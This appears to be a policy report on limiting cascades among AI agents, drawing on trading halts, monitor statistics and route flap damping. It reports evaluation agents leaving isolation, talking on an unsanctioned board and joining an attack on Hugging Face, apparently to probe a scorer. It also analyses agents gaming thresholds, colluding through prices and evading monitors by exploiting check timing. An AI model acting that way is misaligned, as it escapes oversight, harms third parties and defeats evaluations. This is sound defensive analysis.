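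| Possible duty holder | What it can add up | How it can identify the owner | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Calls to its own models | Billing account | What agents do with the answers; agents on other models |
| Marketplace | Everything agents do there | Checks at admission | Activity on other sites |
| Wallet or card issuer | Payments that it approves | Checks when the account was opened | Free actions; the owner's other wallets |
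| Gateway that sponsors agents | All the traffic that it forwards | Contract with the owner | Agents that connect without a sponsor |

Wallets and card issuers come closest today to being able to enforce a cap on each owner. They know their customers, can refuse a payment before it happens, and may lose money if they approve the wrong one. Requiring them to add up the payments made by all of a customer's agents would extend what they already do, but it wouldn't help with free actions.

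Model providers fit the broker's role poorly, though they are an obvious candidate for it when actions are free. A broker can compare an order's value with a limit, but a provider limits requests and tokens, which are a poor guide to an agent's effects on others. A provider might reasonably be required to link accounts that belong to one customer, so that opening a second account doesn't bring a second rate limit. Making the provider answer for everything the agents do afterwards would be much harder.

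A sponsoring gateway would be the closest equivalent to a broker. It would forward all of an owner's traffic, apply one limit to the total, and take responsibility for what it let through. But unlike an exchange, which turns away non-members, most websites and agent servers accept requests from strangers, so an owner could skip the gateway. An airline could accept only sponsored agents, but it would then turn away paying customers whose agents had no sponsor.

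Sponsorship would also answer part of the privacy objection. When a broker's customer is another broker, SEC staff treat the second broker as the customer, and the first sets a single limit for it. The first broker doesn't have to know who the second one's clients are, although it can ask for assurances that those clients have limits too. Agents could work the same way: a ticket site would give a gateway 100,000 requests a day, the gateway would divide them among its customers, and only the gateway would know their names. If the gateway let one customer pose as a thousand, it would use up its own allowance, and its honest customers would have reason to complain.

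Hobbyists who run their own agents would need a gateway to accept them, but a gateway that is liable for its customers has little reason to accept one who pays almost nothing. Hobbyists without a gateway would have to share the pool for unverified agents with the evaders.

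## What should trigger a halt when there is no common price?

Rate limits, spending caps and interaction caps apply all the time, but a halt needs a trigger that distinguishes a cascade from normal activity. Stock exchanges use prices for this. Agent platforms without a common price would need another signal, and every signal researchers have proposed also fluctuates when nothing is wrong.

### What a price does for an exchange

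Anyone can look up the S&P 500 and see the same figure. A 7% fall means much the same whether the index stands at 2,000 or 6,000, so a threshold can stay in place for years. The fall also measures the damage directly, since anyone who holds the index has lost 7%.

A count of agents' messages has none of these advantages. Only the platforms that carry the messages can count them, and they may count differently. Traffic is growing, so a million messages an hour might be alarming this year and normal the next. Heavy traffic is also not harmful in itself.

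When agents trade things that have prices, an operator can still use price as the trigger. A marketplace could stop sales of a laptop if its price halves within a minute, even if only a few agents are involved. But a price trigger can't detect a false claim that agents pass on, a flood of tool calls, or thousands of restaurant tables that agents have booked for free.

### Five substitutes for a price

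Tomašev and colleagues and Reid and colleagues propose several measurements that could trigger a halt or a slowdown. Neither group gives thresholds.

| Trigger | Proposed by | Who could measure it | Harmless event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rapid rise in transactions between agents | Tomašev and colleagues | A marketplace or card network, for its own traffic | Concert tickets going on sale |
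| One group holding an unusual share of resources | Tomašev and colleagues | A model provider or cloud company, if it knows which agents belong together | A laboratory running a large one-off job |
| A high rate of new tool creation | Tomašev and colleagues | The operator of a tool registry | A company publishing its whole catalogue of existing software as tools |
| Many agents switching marketplaces together | Reid and colleagues | A payment network that serves all the marketplaces, in part | A rival marketplace going offline |
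| Sellers' prices moving together | Reid and colleagues | The marketplace | A rise in wholesale costs |

Transaction frequency is the easiest of these to count but possibly the hardest to interpret. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses a standard contagion model that shows why. Harmful events arise on their own at a base rate, and each event triggers η further events on average. If η is below one, the total rate settles at the base rate divided by 1 − η.

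The same arithmetic applies to transactions. With a base rate of 100 an hour and η = 0.5, the total is 200 an hour. If a sale doubles the base rate, the total becomes 400. The total also becomes 400 if the base rate stays at 100 and η rises to 0.75, which is halfway from 0.5 to 1, the point where transactions multiply without limit. A counter shows 400 either way, so telling the two cases apart would require knowing which transactions set off which others, and those records are scattered across companies.

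New tools are a poor trigger for a halt while their normal rate keeps changing. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK government's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An operator who set a threshold for AI-made tools in early 2025 would have had to keep raising it or halt the registry over activity that had become normal.

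Correlated switching is closer to the harm that worries Reid and colleagues, in which shopping agents keep chasing the cheapest insurer. But a single wave of switching may only mean that one insurer has made a good offer. A better trigger would count repeat switches per customer, because in a cycle the same customers switch again and again. Each insurer could count how often a customer leaves and returns, but only a company that serves several insurers could count the moves among all of them.

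Some cascades are too small to affect any of these totals. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook that found 506 attempts in 72 hours, about seven an hour, to plant instructions for other agents to follow. If such an instruction spread between companies, each company would see only a minor oddity, such as an unexpected software call. Reid and colleagues therefore want organisations in a shared environment to pool their monitoring data and report incidents to one another, but they add that nobody has the authority to require this in open environments.

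### Why a 99% accurate monitor is usually wrong

Suppose the organisations pool their data and build a monitor that checks the whole network once an hour. It catches 99% of cascades and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks made when there is no cascade. If one cascade happens in a year and lasts for one check, the other 8,759 checks produce about 88 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms are real.

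The monitor performs badly because cascades are rare (the base-rate problem). For half of its alarms to be right, it could raise a false alarm in only about 1 in 9,000 checks made when no cascade is under way. Checking less often would also reduce false alarms, but a cascade could finish between two checks.

A second monitor helps much more, as long as its errors are independent of the first one's. If both monitors are equally accurate and the operator halts the network only when both raise an alarm, the expected number of false alarms falls from 88 a year to 0.88. The chance of missing a real cascade rises only from 1% to 2%. The table shows the share of alarms that are correct under different assumptions. In the last column, the second monitor repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms.

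| Real cascades | One monitor | Two independent monitors | Two monitors with overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 0.1% | 10% | 0.4% |
| One a year | 1% | 53% | 4% |
| One a month | 12% | 93% | 31% |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI agents, because the public record of their failures is short. An operator therefore can't yet say how far to trust an alarm, even from a well-tested monitor.

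Independent signals are also hard to find. A ticket sale raises the number of transactions, the amount spent and the load on model providers all at once, so any two of those would often give the same false alarm. Cancellations and refunds may be a better second signal, since they should rise more in a cascade of mistaken orders than in a popular sale, but they arrive only after the orders have gone through.

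Nagaraj and Lee derive a limit on how much extra monitors can reduce error. If each monitor's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the average of N monitors has an error variance of σ²(r + (1 − r)/N). With r = 0.5, five monitors reduce the variance by 40%, compared with 80% if their errors were independent, and no number of monitors can reduce it by more than half. They give the example of five monitors that all read the same audit log, so one falsified log would mislead all five.

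An operator can also match the response to the strength of the evidence, as in the tiered responses that Tomašev and colleagues propose. If the operator slowed some agents when only one of two independent monitors raised an alarm, and halted the network when both did, there would be about 173 slowdowns and about two halts a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much disruption each false alarm causes. Stock exchanges accept more than 10,000 halts a year, but each stops a single stock for about five minutes.

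### Deciding in time with partial information

Repeated readings from one monitor can also build up evidence, but collecting them takes time. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, model circuit breakers and other runtime controls as a race between detection and damage.

The model describes an agent's risk with two or three numbers, such as a trading agent's exposure and leverage. These fluctuate at random but tend to return to a normal level. A hidden change, such as a successful prompt injection, may put the agent into a violating state, in which its risk drifts steadily towards a limit. Monitors take noisy readings at intervals, and when the readings suggest that a violation is likely enough, the controller stops the drift.

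For the controller to work, the average time to detect the violation plus the time to react must be shorter than the time the drift takes to reach the limit. The average detection time is

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α) / D),

where Δ is the time between readings, α is the tolerated level of false alarms and D is the amount of evidence in each reading.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, monitors check a trading agent every 0.1 seconds, with α = 0.001 and D = 0.2. Detection takes about 35 readings, or 3.5 seconds, and the reaction takes another 0.05 seconds. The drift takes 20 seconds to reach the limit, so the controller acts well before then. If the monitors checked every 30 seconds instead, the same 35 readings would take more than 17 minutes, and the controller would act long after the drift had reached the limit.

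By the same formula, reducing false alarms by lowering α from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raises the number of readings needed from about 24 to about 47. That is worthwhile for a monitor that reads ten times a second, because it adds only about two seconds. An hourly monitor with the same weak evidence would need almost two days to collect 47 readings.

The results depend on four assumptions about the system:

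- Apart from separate, irreversible events, risk moves gradually. Agents may behave differently, since thousands of them can read the same post within minutes.
- A violation changes the direction in which risk drifts, but not how erratic it is. If violations also made agents more erratic, monitors would have another way to detect them.
- The violation takes the form that the monitors are worst at detecting, within a given range of threats. This suits a deliberate attack and is pessimistic about accidents.
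- The time between readings doesn't coincide with a cycle in the system. Moltbook told its agents to fetch instructions every 30 minutes, so a monitor that took a snapshot every half hour would always catch them at the same stage.

The numbers in the model are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee's simulations mostly agree closely with their formulas, but they check the mathematics and don't measure how quickly real agents go wrong. Nagaraj and Lee name calibration to real systems as the central open problem.

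Some violations are undetectable with a given set of monitors, however fast the monitors run. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations, such as deletions, without recording what the agent deletes. If the agent switches from deleting code in a scratch copy to deleting it in the main version at the same rate, the count stays the same. More monitors of the same type wouldn't help, but one that recorded what was deleted would. A trigger based on transaction frequency has the same limitation, because it can't distinguish a thousand sensible purchases from a thousand mistaken ones.

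Nagaraj and Lee also recommend monitoring what agents attempt as well as what they achieve, because a controller that holds an agent back makes its results look normal and so hides the evidence of a violation. A marketplace would therefore count refused orders as well as completed ones. Otherwise, the operator might see normal figures during a slowdown and lift it while the agents were still trying to place the same orders.

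### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 can be used to test what a trigger could have detected. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents. According to an independent investigation published in August 2026 by METR, which evaluates AI models, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

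The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own technical report, also from August, the company found on 20 July that its agents were the likely source and moved to contain them, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. A process that slow could not have worked as a halt, whatever the threshold.

A volume trigger would probably have missed the activity too. The messages and files average about 58 per agent. If the agents had sent them all during the three days of the attack, each agent would have sent less than one an hour, for a total of about 16 a minute. Even if each message took ten model calls, the total would be 160 calls a minute, or one every seven or eight minutes per agent. That rate is not a surge, and an agent in a cybersecurity test has good reason to be busy anyway.

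A much simpler trigger would have been any message between agents that were supposed to be isolated. There are normally no such messages, and few harmless events could explain one, so the first was a sign of trouble. This trigger avoids most of the base-rate problem. But OpenAI would have had to watch for communication outside the channels it had set up, since a counter on the approved channels would not have recorded these messages.

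Correlated behavior might have been another warning sign, because 700 agents turned to the same outside company. OpenAI, which operated all the agents, was in the best position to see this, while Hugging Face could see only what reached its own systems. Monitoring for a particular motive could have been misleading, since METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

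The rule against any contact requires one operator who can say what is forbidden. In a marketplace, strangers' agents are meant to deal with one another, so no level of contact is obviously wrong. A marketplace could still use narrower rules of this type, such as halting an agent the first time it pays a supplier its principal has never approved.

### Irreversible actions

Even a good trigger can come too late for an action that takes effect immediately, such as a stablecoin payment. Nagaraj and Lee model such actions as random events with a constant rate Λ, so the probability of at least one in a period T is 1 − e^(−ΛT). If an agent takes a disastrous action once in 1,000 days on average, the probability over a year is about 31%. In their model, better monitors, faster readings and a stricter threshold don't lower this probability. Only removing the agent's ability to take the action does,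 as when a trading desk blocks oversized orders before they reach the market.

This result follows almost directly from a fifth assumption, that the action takes no time and that nothing the controller does while the agent is running affects the rate Λ. The assumption is reasonable for a single action that comes without warning, but much less so for a cascade, where one mistaken payment may lead to a thousand more. Halting after the tenth payment can't recover the first ten, but it can prevent the rest.

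Nagaraj and Lee accept that the result weakens if an action takes time to become final. A halt can then work if the delay is longer than detection and reaction combined. Clearance periods therefore also give a slow trigger time to act. The hourly monitor that needs 47 readings would require a clearance period of about two days, whereas a few minutes would be ample for the one that takes ten readings a second.

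### Agents that know the threshold

Agents can also adapt to a trigger once they or their owners know it. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to slow their bursts of transactions to just below a fixed threshold, which they connect to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people use it as a target. An agent can do this without intending to evade the limit. If its developers train it to finish tasks quickly and halts slow it down, it may learn to stay at 999 transactions a minute when the limit is 1,000.

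If 1,000 transactions a minute is a sensible maximum for the market, agents that together stop at 999 are doing what the operator wanted. Staying below the threshold is a problem when the trigger is only a rough measure of harm and agents can lower that measure without reducing the harm, for example by combining ten small orders into one large one or moving part of the trade to another marketplace.

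Agents may also speed up as a threshold approaches. If an agent knows that sales will stop at 1,000 transactions a minute and sees 950, it has a reason to place its order at once. If many agents do this, their early orders trigger the halt.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend triggers that are hidden and change over time, but participants can't check hidden triggers. An operator could instead publish the measurement and a range, then choose the exact threshold at random each day. With a range of 800 to 1,200 transactions a minute, a group of agents that held steady at 999 would trigger a halt on about half of all days, and would have to stay below 800 to be sure of avoiding one. The operator could give an outside auditor the day's threshold in the morning and publish it at night, so that participants could confirm that it hadn't changed.

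The timing of checks needs similar treatment. Nagaraj and Lee compare schedules for monitors that each take one reading per interval. If six monitors all read on the hour, an agent has 60 minutes between checks. If they take turns every ten minutes, the gap is short, but the agent can predict each check. They recommend having each monitor read at a random time within its own ten-minute slot, which keeps the gap to 20 minutes at most and makes the exact time hard to guess.

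Developers can make adaptation worse by training agents against the monitor. Reid and colleagues warn about this for agents that openly agree to raise prices. An agent that learns to avoid sending suspicious messages may still collude through its prices or the timing of its bids, which the monitor doesn't check.

Platforms could also game a shared trigger, because they would supply the figures. A marketplace that earns a fee on every sale might under-report transactions to avoid a halt. Nagaraj and Lee show that the median of several monitors' reports withstands false ones as long as fewer than half are false, whereas a single false report can move an average by any amount. Using the median makes detection about 57% slower, and the method works only when all the monitors measure the same thing. If ten marketplaces each count their own sales, the counts have to be added together, and one false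 count makes the total wrong. A company that bases its trigger on its own records doesn't have to trust anyone else's figures, but it can react only to the part of a cascade that reaches it.

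## What does route flap damping show about damping without a central operator?

A company can always damp using its own records, as internet operators have done since the mid-1990s. In route flap damping, each network temporarily ignores routes that keep changing. This requires no central operator, common plan or shared measurement. The mechanism had a serious design flaw, and engineers found a simple repair. Researchers later measured how many networks still used the flawed settings.

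### How an unstable route spreads trouble

The internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks, such as internet providers, universities and large companies. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can reach. A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbours, and each neighbour adds itself to the path and passes the announcement on. Routers, the machines that direct traffic, store the paths they receive from each neighbour and choose one for each block. If the choice changes, the router sends its neighbours an update. If a connection fails, the network withdraws the route, and the withdrawal spreads in the same way.

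A route "flaps" when it keeps disappearing and coming back, for example because of a faulty cable. In the early 1990s, every flap at the edge of the internet made work for all the core routers. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998), the standard for route flap damping, describes how a router with too many updates to process could lose contact with its neighbours, which caused more updates and could overload other routers. In the worst case the failures repeated in a cycle, and engineers had already seen this happen.

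### The penalty and its two thresholds

A router that uses damping keeps a separate penalty for each address block and each neighbour. It works as follows:

1. Each change to the route adds a fixed amount to the penalty.
2. Between changes the penalty decays exponentially. With a half-life of H minutes, a penalty p falls to p × 2^(−t/H) after t minutes.
3. When the penalty exceeds the suppress threshold, the router stops using the route. If it has no other route to the block, it tells its other neighbours that it can no longer reach it.
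4. When the penalty falls below the lower reuse threshold, the router starts using the route again.

The amounts depend on the manufacturer. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, list the defaults of two major ones:

| Setting | Cisco | Juniper |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a withdrawal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Penalty for announcing the route again | 0 | 1,000 |
| Penalty for a change of path or other details | 500 | 500 |
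| Suppress threshold | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Reuse threshold | 750 | 750 |
| Half-life | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Longest suppression | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

Suppose a route's penalty has reached 3,000 and the route then stays stable. The penalty falls to 1,500 after 15 minutes and to the reuse threshold of 750 after 30, so the router ignores the route for 30 minutes. In general, the wait is H × log₂(p / reuse threshold), where H is the penalty's half-life and p is its current value. Each further change adds to the penalty and extends the wait, up to the maximum.

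Unlike a five-minute trading halt, the suppression lasts longer for a route that has been more unstable. Villamizar and colleagues wanted the delay to be proportional to the instability they expected in future, and they considered recent history a good guide to that. They also wanted routers to delay using an unstable route but to report its loss without delay, because other networks would otherwise keep sending traffic along a route that no longer worked.

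Damping can miss routes that flap slowly. If a route disappears every T minutes and the half-life is H minutes, its penalty just after each withdrawal approaches 1,000 / (1 − 2^(−T/H)). With T and H both at 15, the penalty approaches 2,000 but never exceeds it, so on Cisco's defaults a route could fail four times an hour indefinitely without being suppressed. Villamizar and colleagues advise setting the half-life considerably longer than the period of the flapping an operator wants to stop, but a longer half-life also keeps recovered routes out of use for longer.

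### One failure, four changes

Operators ran into trouble with damping early on. Barber, Doran and colleagues (1998), in *RIPE Routing-WG Recommendation for coordinated route-flap damping parameters*, describe a failed software upgrade on a provider's main router. The router restarted three times within ten minutes, and some other networks then ignored the provider's smallest address blocks for more than three hours. RIPE, a European forum for network operators, responded by recommending that networks wait for a fourth flap before suppressing a route, and suppress it for an hour at most. It also exempted "golden networks", such as those of the root name servers, which computers need to look up internet addresses by name.

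The same document reports a case in which a customer moved its line from one modem to another, causing one flap. Routers in a network further away counted four flaps and suppressed the customer's route. Barber and colleagues suspected that the many links between the two networks had multiplied the flap, but they also called the behaviour apparently buggy and left the solution to the manufacturers.

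Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, showed that this could happen even when every router followed the rules. In their example, networks A, B, C, D and E are all connected to one another. A has the only direct link to a destination, and a sixth network, X, is connected only to E. When A's link fails, the following happens:

| What E does | Path that E announces to X | Penalty that X adds |
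|---|---|---|
| Loses A's direct route and switches to B's | E–B–A | 500 |
| Learns that B now goes through C | E–B–C–A | 500 |
| Loses that path and switches to another old one | E–C–D–B–A | 500 |
| Runs out of paths | None (withdrawal) | 1,000 |

None of the alternative paths works, because they all end at the same broken link. But the paths stored in E's router don't show this, so the router tries one after another until the other networks have withdrawn theirs too. Engineers call this path exploration. X's penalty reaches almost 2,500, above Cisco's threshold, although the link has failed only once.

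If A repairs the link a few minutes later, A to E can all reach the destination again almost at once. Users at X, the furthest from the fault, stay cut off because X still ignores E's route. Mao and colleagues say this lasts at least 15 minutes, and the formula gives about 25.

This differs from retry amplification, where programs repeat a failed request. Here, each update correctly reports a new choice, but X mistakenly counts the updates as separate failures.

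Mao and colleagues reproduced the effect on Cisco and Juniper routers in a laboratory with four connected networks. They also simulated larger groups of networks in which a link failed and came back 500 seconds later. Routes in these simulations took up to an hour to recover with damping and less than 30 seconds without it. More alternative paths didn't always make suppression more likely, so a network's number of connections alone doesn't predict its risk.

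The simulations also show how two damping rules can interact. BGP routers normally wait 30 seconds between announcements to a neighbour about the same block, so they may combine several quick changes into one update. When Mao and colleagues shortened the wait to 5 seconds, the routers sent more updates, the penalties rose, and suppression lasted longer.

The order in which routers lift their suppressions also matters. In another set of simulations, Pei, Massey and Zhang found that false suppression caused by path exploration accounted for only 30% of the delay after a single flap. Routers that suppressed a route at different times also resumed using it at different times, and each resumption could send new updates to other routers and affect their penalties. Damping worked as intended only when a route flapped persistently.

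### A higher threshold

Mao and colleagues proposed a modest change called selective flap damping. Routers would stop penalising a series of changes that all go in one direction, such as ever longer paths, because that pattern is typical of path exploration. This change removed the problem in every network layout they studied.

In 2006, RIPE reported that manufacturers had done nothing to make such changes and that internet providers had expressed no desire for them. It cited a measurement in which one withdrawal turned into 41 BGP events a few networks away. Routers had also become much more powerful, so unstable routes did less harm. RIPE concluded that "the cure has become worse than the disease" and advised providers not to use damping.

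Pelsser and colleagues found a way to make damping usable through measurements they made in 2010 and published in 2011. They fed live updates from a large provider and an internet exchange into a router for a week. They found that 3% of address blocks caused 36% of the updates, so a much higher threshold could suppress the blocks that caused the most updates and spare nearly all the others. The table gives their results for three thresholds. The last column is calculated from the penalty formula, for a route whose penalty rises by 1,000 at each withdrawal.

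| Suppress threshold | Blocks suppressed during the week | Reduction in updates | Slowest steady flapping that leads to suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Cisco's default) | 13.16% | 47% | Just under every 15 minutes |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% | About every 4 minutes |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% | Just under every 2 minutes |

RIPE reports somewhat higher shares of suppressed blocks for the same research, such as 0.63% at a threshold of 12,000, but the pattern is the same. Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 loses more than half of the reduction in updates but spares 90% of the blocks suppressed at 2,000.

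RIPE reversed its advice in 2013 and recommended a threshold of at least 6,000. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, followed in 2014 with the document by Pelsser and colleagues. That document recommends at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators.

A threshold of 12,000 also requires a change to another setting. With a reuse threshold of 750, a half-life of 15 minutes and a maximum suppression of 60 minutes, the penalty can't rise above 750 × 2⁴ = 12,000, so an operator who changed only the threshold would have switched damping off without noticing. The 2014 standard warns that such a limit exists and requires manufacturers to raise a separate internal maximum to at least 50,000.

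Neither document required new defaults. The 2014 standard says that manufacturers SHOULD NOT change theirs, to avoid breaking networks that rely on them. RIPE said that manufacturers might raise the default threshold to 6,000, but that this could surprise operators who use the default. Anyone who switched damping on without reading the advice would therefore still get the threshold that had caused the trouble.

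### What networks were doing in 2020

For two decades nobody measured how many networks used damping. Many operators assumed it had almost disappeared after RIPE's 2006 advice. Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* by making their own routes flap.

Researchers announced and withdrew address blocks from seven sites around the world. They sent an update every 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 or 15 minutes in two-hour bursts, with a pause of two or six hours after each burst. Public collectors recorded which updates arrived at hundreds of other networks. If a network on the path was damping, the announcements disappeared during the burst, and a last one arrived well after the burst had ended, once the penalty had decayed.

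This showed which paths included a damping network, but not which network it was. The researchers gave each network i an unknown probability qᵢ of not damping a route. If the networks act independently, the chance that a path shows no damping is the product of its networks' qᵢ values. A network that appears on many undamped paths therefore probably doesn't damp, which makes it more likely that the other networks on its damped paths do. A computer simulation then found the values that best fitted all the paths, with a measure of certainty for each.

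The study found that at least 9.1% of the measured networks used damping. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses networks that damp only their own customers and damping networks that sit behind another one. The researchers also surveyed operators and received 75 replies. Every operator who replied from a network identified as damping confirmed that it used damping, and the method found 87% of the damping networks that could be checked.

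About 60% of the nearly 50 operators who gave details used the manufacturers' defaults. These operators may not be typical, but the measurements also showed that the largest group of damping networks behaved as the old defaults would, reacting to updates every 5 minutes but not every 10. APNIC's article about the research, *A look at Route Flap Damping in the wild* (2020), reports that some operators kept the defaults because they didn't expect manufacturers to ship harmful settings.

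A few networks that use damping can affect many paths, because a path crosses several networks and only one of them needs to damp it. About 18% of the paths in the study showed damping, roughly twice the share of networks that used it. Some operators also did not treat all their neighbours the same. Verizon, for instance, damped routes from all its neighbours in the data except one.

In 2021, Mosig, Bush and colleagues tested whether the recommended thresholds still worked after a decade in which update volume had grown tenfold (*Revisiting Recommended BGP Route Flap Damping Configurations*). They ran a software copy of the Cisco and Juniper rules on a week of updates from June 2020, recorded at 50 points in 25 networks. With the default thresholds, 29% of IPv4 address blocks and 37% of blocks in the newer IPv6 format would have been suppressed by at least one of these points. The recommended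 range of 6,000 to 12,000 still worked, though they preferred at least 10,000. They argued that changing the defaults was now the most important step, perhaps with a warning for operators who still used the old values.

In March 2026, operators still disagreed about how widely networks used damping. On the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group, Saku Ytti (2026) wrote that almost no one used it and that it hadn't been best practice in years. Randy Bush (2026), who had worked on most of the studies above, replied that about 9% of networks still damped with the old settings. His figure came from the 2020 study, so the exchange adds no new evidence about current use. Ytti also noted that extremely unstable address blocks still send many thousands of updates a day across the internet, so the behaviour that damping was meant to stop has continued after most networks stopped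 damping.

### Counting one event as many

An AI agent could apply the same method to the agents it deals with. A purchasing agent might add to a seller's penalty whenever the seller changed or withdrew an offer, stop ordering while the penalty was high, and resume once it had decayed enough. It could do this without a shared measure or anyone's permission. Of the conditions behind trading halts, only identification would still apply, because the purchasing agent has to recognise the same seller each time.

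Damping by agents could also repeat the routers' mistake of counting one failure several times. Suppose a wholesaler runs out of a part that several resellers offer, and the resellers' agents also buy from one another. A buyer's agent deals with only one reseller. That reseller loses its usual source, switches its offer to a second reseller's stock, then to a third's, then to a fourth's, and finally withdraws it. The buyer's agent sees four changes caused by one shortage. If it used Cisco's settings and counted each switch of source as 500 penalty points, it could refuse the part for about 25 minutes after the first switch, even if the wholesaler restocked within five.

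The most direct remedy is to count causes. If each message carried a label for the event that started it, the buyer's agent could recognise the four changes as one shortage. Pei and colleagues proposed a similar method for routers, called root cause notification. But every agent in the chain would have to pass the label on, and a dishonest one could reuse an old label to hide a new change. A simpler method, which a buyer's agent can use alone, is to wait a minute after the first change and count only the net result, which here is one withdrawal. That would fail if news of the shortage took longer than a minute to travel through the resellers.

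The other defence is a high threshold, which works for routes because a few of them cause much of the traffic. Agent traffic might be similar. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote about a third of all comments in one dataset, but that is a single site, and nobody has published comparable figures for agents that trade or call tools across companies. A platform could find out by calculating penalties without enforcing them. Pelsser and colleagues suggested such a test mode for routers, so that operators could see which routes a setting would suppress before it took effect.

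### Defaults and solitary decisions

Flap damping complicates the case for putting interaction limits into software kits, because a bad default can stay in use long after the advice has changed. Mao and colleagues explained the flaw in 2002, and Gray and colleagues found networks still using the old defaults in 2020.

Agent kits have an advantage over routers because developers update them often. A kit could give each default an expiry date, after which it warns developers or prompts them to make an explicit choice. The warning that Mosig and colleagues propose would do much the same for routers.

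Damping is easy to start but hard to trace because each operator decides alone. A network can protect itself without anyone's agreement, and the networks behind it benefit too. But when a damping router has no other route, its neighbours receive an ordinary withdrawal, which looks like a broken link. In 1998, Barber and colleagues gave this difficulty in tracing as a reason for operators to use common settings. If a distant network damped more strictly than a customer's own provider, the customer could still reach nearby parts of the internet but wouldn't know where the problem was. Even after the provider had fixed the fault, it might have to contact operators all over the internet to get the penalties cleared.

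Agents could avoid much of this because they can explain their refusals. A purchasing agent could reply that it has suspended a seller until 14:30 because of repeated changes, and say where to object. The seller would then know whom to contact, which a network operator in 1998 often didn't. But the reply would also reveal roughly where the threshold lies, which would make it easier to game.

Ytti suggested that damping might be useful if it lowered a router's preference for an unstable route instead of suppressing it. X in the example would then have kept its only route, while a network with a stable alternative would have used that. A purchasing agent could likewise rank an erratic seller below the others and still buy from it when nobody else had the part.

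### Where agents differ from routes

Flap damping depends on an identity that is hard to change. A network's customers and servers use its addresses, so it can't escape a penalty by moving to a new block every half hour. An agent that can register again in seconds can reset its penalty to zero. A platform could start every newcomer with a penalty of 3,000 and let it decay, so that a new identity would have to wait 30 minutes and an agent with a lower penalty would gain nothing by switching. But honest newcomers would have to wait too, and an owner could prepare spare identities in advance.

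Most route flapping is accidental, so the penalty only has to contain faults, not withstand deliberate evasion. An AI agent's owner, however, may profit from repeated changes, for example by placing and cancelling orders to mislead other buyers. At a threshold of 6,000, that owner could cancel an order every five minutes all day without being suppressed.

An attacker can also create false flaps to get a victim's route suppressed, as Pelsser and colleagues note. Similarly, an attacker could send a rival's agent a stream of requests that make it revise its offers, until buyers' agents stop dealing with it. Signed messages wouldn't prevent this, because the revisions would be genuine. A higher threshold makes the attack harder, as it does for routes.

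A router can recognise a change without interpreting it, because BGP has only a few kinds of update. Messages between agents are often free text, so damping suits their structured parts, such as prices, orders and cancellations. Even there, damping detects only instability. The contact list that misled the AI Village agents for four days never changed, and neither did their belief in it, so its penalty would have stayed at zero.

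## What does a false or excessive halt cost?

Flap damping cut off working connections when routers counted one failure as several. Trading halts can do similar harm. The best-documented case is the morning of 24 August 2015, when US exchanges halted individual stocks and funds 1,278 times. More than 60% of those halts stopped trading while the price was recovering from a plunge.

### How arbitrage keeps a fund's price near its value

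Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs). An ETF owns a basket of assets, such as shares in every S&P 500 company, and investors trade shares in the fund on an exchange. Exchange-traded products are a slightly wider group that also includes notes linked to an index.

A fund share trades separately from the shares the fund holds, so its price can drift from their value. Arbitrage narrows this gap by raising the price of whichever is cheaper and lowering the price of the other. If the fund share trades at $98 and the underlying shares are worth $100, a trading firm can buy the fund share and sell the underlying shares, earning $2 before costs. Certain large firms, called authorised participants, can then exchange the fund share for the underlying shares with the fund.

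For this to work, the firm needs a reliable price for the basket, a way to trade both sides at about the same time, and confidence that both trades will stand. In a speech reported in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes LULD*, SEC chair White warned that a product can trade far from its implied value if the underlying market becomes disorderly or these firms withdraw.

### The first fifteen minutes

SEC staff reconstructed the morning in a research note, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the note's summary.

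Share prices had fallen in Asia, and the selling spread to New York before the 9:30 opening. SPY, the most heavily traded ETF, which tracks the S&P 500, was more than 5% below Friday's close. Futures on the same index fell by their 5% limit and stopped trading from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY opened 5.2% down and was 7.8% down by 9:35, but it was back above its opening price by 9:40.

Many of the sell orders were "market orders", which accept any price. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a review by the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), reports that the exchange executed about six times the usual volume of market orders in the first half hour. Many probably began as stop-loss orders, which turn into market orders once the price falls to a chosen level. In InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug.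 24 market slide* (2016), the financial adviser Theodore Feight says that his clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening, and that orders meant to limit losses to 15% sold at losses of 30%. Although each stop-loss order is meant to protect one investor, thousands of them together push a falling price down further.

Buyers were scarce too. SEC staff found that the number of shares on offer near the best price was more than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below normal for exchange-traded products.

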